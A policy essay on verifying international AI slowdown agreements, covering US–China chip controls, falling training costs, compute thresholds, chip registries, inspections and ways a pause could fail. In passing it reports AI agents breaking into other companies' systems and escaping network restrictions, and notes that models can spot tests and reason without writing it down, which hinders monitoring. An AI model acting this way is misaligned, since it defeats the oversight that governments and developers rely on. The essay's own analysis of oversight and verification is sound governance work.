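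The Commerce Department tightened its controls on November 16, and three days later Trump and Xi reached their understanding on military AI. So controls don't prevent every agreement, but this one required little of either side. Asking China to stop training better models would require far more trust. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, that farm trade was an easier subject for the two countries than AI or chip controls.

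The Montreal Protocol suggests a better way to use export controls. Its trade restrictions applied to countries outside the treaty and ended for any country that joined. Today's American controls would continue whatever China did about AI safety, so they punish China without giving it a reason to slow down. The United States could instead offer to sell better chips for use in monitored data centres if China accepted the same limits on AI development that applied to American companies.

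This offer is risky because China would keep the chips if the agreement collapsed, and its lag might shrink. The chips would therefore have to arrive gradually, with inspectors in place before each delivery. The offer will also lose value as China learns to make its own chips. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips, but he also said it had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own supply.

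### Whether China is the less cautious actor

American opponents of a slowdown usually assume that China would go ahead on weaker evidence of safety, and there is some support for this. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models and can't take them back if a model turns out to be dangerous. Bessent says that people are already using Chinese models in cyberattacks. In September 2025 CAISI reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions. CAISI belongs to a government that wants American companies to win, but the difference is too large to dismiss for that reason.

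A developer with careless safeguards against misuse wouldn't necessarily build a system it thought it couldn't control. The Chinese government also restrains its technology companies more than the American government does. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering many kinds of generative AI to the Chinese public. The government can make a company give up large sums at short notice. In November 2020, it halted the financial company Ant Group's share sale, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to start.

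These examples show that Beijing could enforce a slowdown, but not that it wants one. Its assessments of AI focus on political content at least as much as on catastrophic risk. Xi also risks little by calling for human control, because China is behind and would benefit if the United States slowed down. Trump has more to lose from a slowdown because American companies are ahead.

The most serious publicly known failures of control in 2026 happened at American companies. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems in July, and another agent got around its network restrictions in September. This may be because American companies have more capable models and disclose more of their accidents. Even so, the public record makes it hard to argue that American developers are careful enough to be trusted with a race.

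For now, the United States sets the date of dangerous AI, because American companies are ahead and their government won't slow them down. Dangerous AI would arrive at the same time even if every Chinese developer stopped tomorrow. China's caution would matter only if American developers waited. If all American developers stopped for two years and China kept going, the delay would be about six months. If China also waited, it could be the full two years. With a 20% chance that China would wait, the expected delay would be almost ten months.

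The easiest way to improve that 20% guess would be to make China a specific offer. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Either could propose that their leading developers wait 60 days before using new models for AI research, with inspectors from both countries verifying that they do. If China refused fair terms, that would be better evidence of its intentions than the speeches and newspaper articles so far.

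## Keeping an agreement effective as AI gets cheaper to build

An agreement that includes every developer able to build dangerous AI today will probably leave out some that can build it in three years. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power, so more companies and states will gradually be able to afford a dangerous system. For the same reason, a fixed limit on computing power allows more capable models every year.

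### How fast the requirements fall

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed for a given capability falls each year, with a central estimate of about sixfold. They put 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then measured how much capability rises with computing power alone, using three families of Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. They attributed the rest of the improvement in frontier models to better algorithms.

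The table applies this rate to a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today, assuming an H100 chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and rents for $2 an hour.

| Years from now | Operations needed | H100s needed to finish in 90 days | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 12,900 | $56 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2,100 | $9 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 360 | $1.5 million |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 60 | $260,000 |

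MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s outside a monitored site. After three years, 16 chips could do this run in about eleven months, and after four years, they could do it in eight weeks.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Estimates from the three Llama families differ, and the full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. Progress was slower in image recognition in an earlier period. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the computing power needed to match a 2012 model fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. Small developers may also benefit less than large ones, because some innovations work differently at different scales, but Ho and colleagues didn't have enough data to test this. The table also leaves out the experiments that come before a training run and the chips needed to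 use the finished model.

Even so, the number of potential builders could grow quickly. Company sizes roughly follow Zipf's law, so if the cost of the run falls to a tenth, about ten times as many companies can afford it. If five developers can afford the run today, this rule suggests that 30 could after one year and 180 after two. Most of them would lack the skill or the desire to build dangerous AI, so these are upper limits. But if 30 developers each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous step safe, the chance that at least one went ahead would be 96%, compared with 41% for five.

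As more companies become able to build dangerous AI, agreements between governments can remain effective more easily than agreements between companies, because a government can bind every company on its territory. Even if hundreds of companies gained this ability, a treaty might need only a few new members, though each government would have many more companies to police.

### Why a limit of 10²⁶ operations misses frontier models

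California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide which models count as frontier models. On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 had used less than that, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan also thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in any one run, even with no limit on its internal research. He still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need so much of it. A limit on the total computing power a company uses for research could therefore slow it down when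 a limit on single runs wouldn't.

Since June, Anthropic has called for lowering the legal threshold to 10²⁵ operations. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the improvement would cancel out that change in about 15 months. At that rate, MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ would have to fall to 10²² in two and a half years to keep prohibiting the same capabilities. The lower limit would prohibit runs that 16 chips can finish in a week, including a lot of ordinary science.

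Legislators rarely update rules that fast, and they have other gaps to fix. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 didn't cover the July attack by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the attack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

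*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on LessWrong, called Kaplan's disclosure "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on checking computing power. Vladimir Nesov replied that the strongest Claude models may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations, since Kaplan was describing most models, not all. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ and methods have become three times as efficient since, matching it would still take 10²⁶. Nesov may be right, but if methods keep improving sixfold a year, another threefold gain would take only about seven months.

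OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed basing limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Each company would stop when its model's loss fell to an agreed level, and continue only once it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), responding in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

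- Loss misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 (0.876 against 0.902), but o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index and GPT-4.5 only 137. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
- A company can make its loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers don't pay for low loss. To score worse on a capability index, it would have to sell a worse product or cheat.
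- A company that reaches the limit may turn to heavier reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous because flaws in how it rewards a model can teach bad behaviour.

As evidence for the last point, Kaplan compares four Claude models that went through later training together. Their scores for misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. He calls this result preliminary, since the largest model was also the most likely to notice that it was in a test. But better pretraining also creates a danger that worries OpenAI, because it lets models do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor.

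Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also measure the finished model's overall capability, its ability to escape monitoring, and how much AI research AI systems do without people. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* similarly proposes tracking AI's share of research, the oversight of AI agents, and the use of computing power.

These measures suit companies that let evaluators in, but they can't reveal a developer nobody knows about. Several also give results only once the model exists, when somebody could already steal or misuse it. A limit on computing power applies before training starts. An agreement could use both, with capability tests showing when the computing limit is out of date. If a model trained with 10²⁴ operations is more capable than the limit was meant to allow, the limit is too high.

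### What inspectors can and can't detect

Inspectors could start with chips, because only a few companies make advanced ones. Manufacturers could record each chip's serial number, and owners could report where it is. For chips that already exist, Scher and colleagues propose combining supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, intelligence, electricity data and short-notice inspections. Inspectors could check a random sample of the chips at a site instead of counting them all. If 1% of a data centre's chips have disappeared, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of noticing.

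A registry can't reveal chips that nobody entered in it, and even a small gap matters. Suppose the world has the equivalent of 20 million H100s and the registry covers 99% of them. The missing 200,000, about as many chips as in Colossus 1, could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in six days. For the same run to take the unregistered chips a year, the registry would have to cover 99.98%.

Monitoring electricity use and satellite images can help find large unregistered sites. The 12,900 H100s in the table would draw about 9 megawatts, not counting cooling. Sixteen would draw about 11 kilowatts, as much as nine average American homes, so nobody would notice them from outside.

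Inside a known data centre, software can use power draw and memory use to infer what the chips are doing. This may be enough to distinguish training a model from running one, but telling a banned experiment from a permitted one would be harder. Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors continuing physical access at first, while engineers develop tamper-resistant monitoring built into the chips.

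Companies can also keep records that an auditor checks. Larsen and Dean propose that a company log every job on its chips, including the chip-hours, the user and, for research, the code and data. It would publish a summary perhaps every two weeks and describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that it doesn't count as capabilities research. Because the logged hours must add up to the hours available, a company would struggle to hide a large training run on its own chips. It could still rent chips elsewhere or label capabilities research as safety work. Larsen and Dean think their basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown, but they think further checks could limit the error to about 6%.

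Records of large runs can also expose research done somewhere else. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reviews 28 ways to check that nobody is doing banned AI research. One is to examine the code of training runs on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods. A secret team might invent a better algorithm on a few machines, but it would need many more chips to use the algorithm at full scale. If the team used a monitored data centre, the new method in its code would reveal the secret research.

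Evaluators who work inside a company can see models that the public can't. In November, Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on its capability index, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, its best released model. American nuclear regulators have kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, so a permanent presence is practical. But evaluators may be unable to share what they find. METR published its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic sensibly wanted to avoid helping other developers, but without that evidence a rival has to trust METR's judgement. Embedded evaluators also can't see a laboratory that the company hasn't told them about.

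Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective means of detecting secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial wrongdoing 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, as well as asylum for whistleblowers and their families. If each person on a secret project had an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, somebody on a project of 500 people would almost certainly report it that year. With 50 people, the chance falls to 39%, and with 10 it is under 10%. Whistleblowing will therefore become less reliable as AI takes over the work of researchers and projects need fewer people.

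Nuclear inspections show why intelligence has to supplement visits to declared sites. Before the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear facilities but missed a large secret weapons programme. In 2002, an Iranian exile group publicly revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz. Acting on such information can be politically difficult. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but none has ever done so.

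### How an agreement could fail

These checks leave at least four ways for an agreement to fail.

| Failure | Warning sign | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A secret project | Missing chips, unexplained electricity use, experts who suddenly stop publishing | Whistleblower rewards, intelligence and short-notice inspections |
| Open release of model weights | Open-weight models approach the level needed to automate AI research | Tests before release and stronger security against theft |
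| Algorithmic research on small machines | A model is more capable than its computing power would explain | Research limits and review of training code |
| A stockpile of chips | Companies order more chips than their permitted work needs | Limits on total chips and a gradual restart |

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest of these problems. A secret project today needs both experts and chips, but it will need only chips once AI can do the research. As requirements fall, inspectors also have less time to catch it. In the earlier example, inspectors needed eight months to find and stop a state that needed nine to build a dangerous system. If those nine months were all training time, a sixfold improvement in algorithms would cut them to six weeks, far less than the eight months the inspectors need.

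Publishing a model's weights could give a secret project its automated researchers. The best open-weight model was about two months behind the public frontier at its release, so if an agreement stopped new training but let companies publish their existing models, nearly all of the leaders' capabilities would soon spread. If a state stole the weights, the effect would be the same.

Banning all open weights would hurt the independent safety researchers and small companies that depend on them. A ban on releasing only the models that could do substantial AI research would make more sense. But evaluators can't yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do, so they may approve one that turns out to be dangerous after somebody trains it further.

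Research on small machines is even harder to stop. Scher cites Peter Barnett's finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100s for around half of the innovations behind two leading models. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. A small team still has a serious handicap, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones and it can't tell which of its promising ideas will work at scale.

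Restricting research could therefore make an agreement last much longer without stopping every experiment. At the sixfold rate, it would take about three years before 16 H100s could produce, in a year of running, a result that needs 10²⁶ operations today. Scher guesses that a ban would reduce worldwide effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If each tenfold cut in effort makes progress 2.5 times slower, the three years become about seven with 10% of the effort left and about 18 with 1%. These figures are speculative, and automated researchers could replace the people who obeyed the ban.

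Companies that stockpile chips during a pause could later make up part of the lost time. Suppose the number of chips normally doubles each year while algorithms improve sixfold, so that effective computing power grows twelvefold. During a two-year pause, algorithmic research stops but companies keep buying chips at the usual rate. They restart with four times as many chips, which is worth about seven months of normal progress. Even if they use all the chips at once, the pause still delays them by about 17 months. If algorithms had also kept improving at full speed, the companies could make up the whole two years.

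Companies could use the extra chips to serve customers during the pause, so a stockpile needn't sit idle or look suspicious. Limiting the total number of chips would prevent stockpiling, but would also limit harmless uses of AI. A gradual restart would restrict those uses less. Governments could raise the maximum size of a training run in steps, with tests of the new models after each step.

A paused program can restart suddenly, as nuclear testing showed. When the Soviet Union ended the testing moratorium in September 1961, it carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, which must have taken a lot of preparation. The United States concluded that it should always be ready to resume, and after the partial test ban of 1963 it maintained the ability to restart atmospheric tests quickly if the Soviets broke the treaty. Readiness can deter cheating, but it also makes a restart faster and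 more tempting. An AI agreement would face the same tension, so equal limits on both sides' stockpiles are safer than relying on either side's restraint.

### Whether a pause favours reckless developers

Critics of a pause argue that careful developers will obey it and reckless ones won't, so a reckless developer will build the first dangerous system. Secrecy could add to the danger, since a hidden project can't use outside evaluators or openly consult safety researchers. In April 1979, four years after a treaty banning biological weapons took effect, anthrax escaped from a secret Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. It killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat.

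Supporters can reply that fewer developers would cheat, and that those who did would progress more slowly. Scher thinks established AI companies would generally obey the law, and that lone researchers would make slow progress, if any. That leaves secret state projects as the main danger. A state has the resources to succeed, though its leaders may also fear losing control of the system.

How much a pause helps depends on how likely it is that a developer breaking the agreement finishes first. Suppose the risk is 40% if today's leaders go ahead now, 10% if they wait six years and use the time well, and 80% if a cheat finishes first. The six-year pause then reduces the overall risk if the chance of a cheat finishing first is below about 43%. If a one-year pause would cut the leaders' risk only to 32%, that chance has to be below about 17% for the pause to help.

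The chance of successful cheating also rises as AI gets cheaper to build, so a longer pause isn't always safer. Suppose the leaders' risk has fallen to 20% and another year would cut it to 16%. Waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of successful cheating during that year is below about 6%. Governments should therefore keep estimating how well they can detect secret projects, and extend a pause only while detection is good enough.

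### Limits on publishing algorithms

Supporters of research restrictions disagree with the AI Futures Project about whether developers should publish new algorithms. The project's Plan A, as backslashN describes it, would make algorithmic progress public, on the grounds that inspectors would be monitoring every cluster large enough to use it. Publication would remove much of the advantage a developer gains from secret research. But if a few hundred unmonitored chips are enough to use the new methods, publishing them helps the projects the agreement is meant to prevent. A commenter replying to backslashN concluded that a pause under Plan A couldn't last as long as its creators assumed.

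Scher's review includes the opposite policy, in which inspectors check research for banned content before publication. The United States already treats nuclear weapon designs as secret by default, and can stop inventors from publishing patent applications that threaten national security. The physicists' committee of 1940 also delayed papers on fission. But an algorithm can be short enough for anyone to remember and pass on. In 1995 MIT Press printed the source code of the encryption program PGP as a book, because American export rules restricted the software but not printed text.

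Courts may not accept broad censorship either. In 1979 the US government won an order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper published similar information. A ban on AI research would affect far more people. But Scher expects monitoring AI systems that do research to raise fewer legal objections than monitoring people.

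The leading companies already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons, so a publication rule would most affect universities and companies that publish their work. A narrow rule could delay publication only of methods that greatly reduce the cost of training a frontier model. Like a cap on capabilities research, it would still have difficult borderline cases. Scher deliberately leaves open which research an agreement should ban, so governments would have to decide this before inspectors could enforce a ban.
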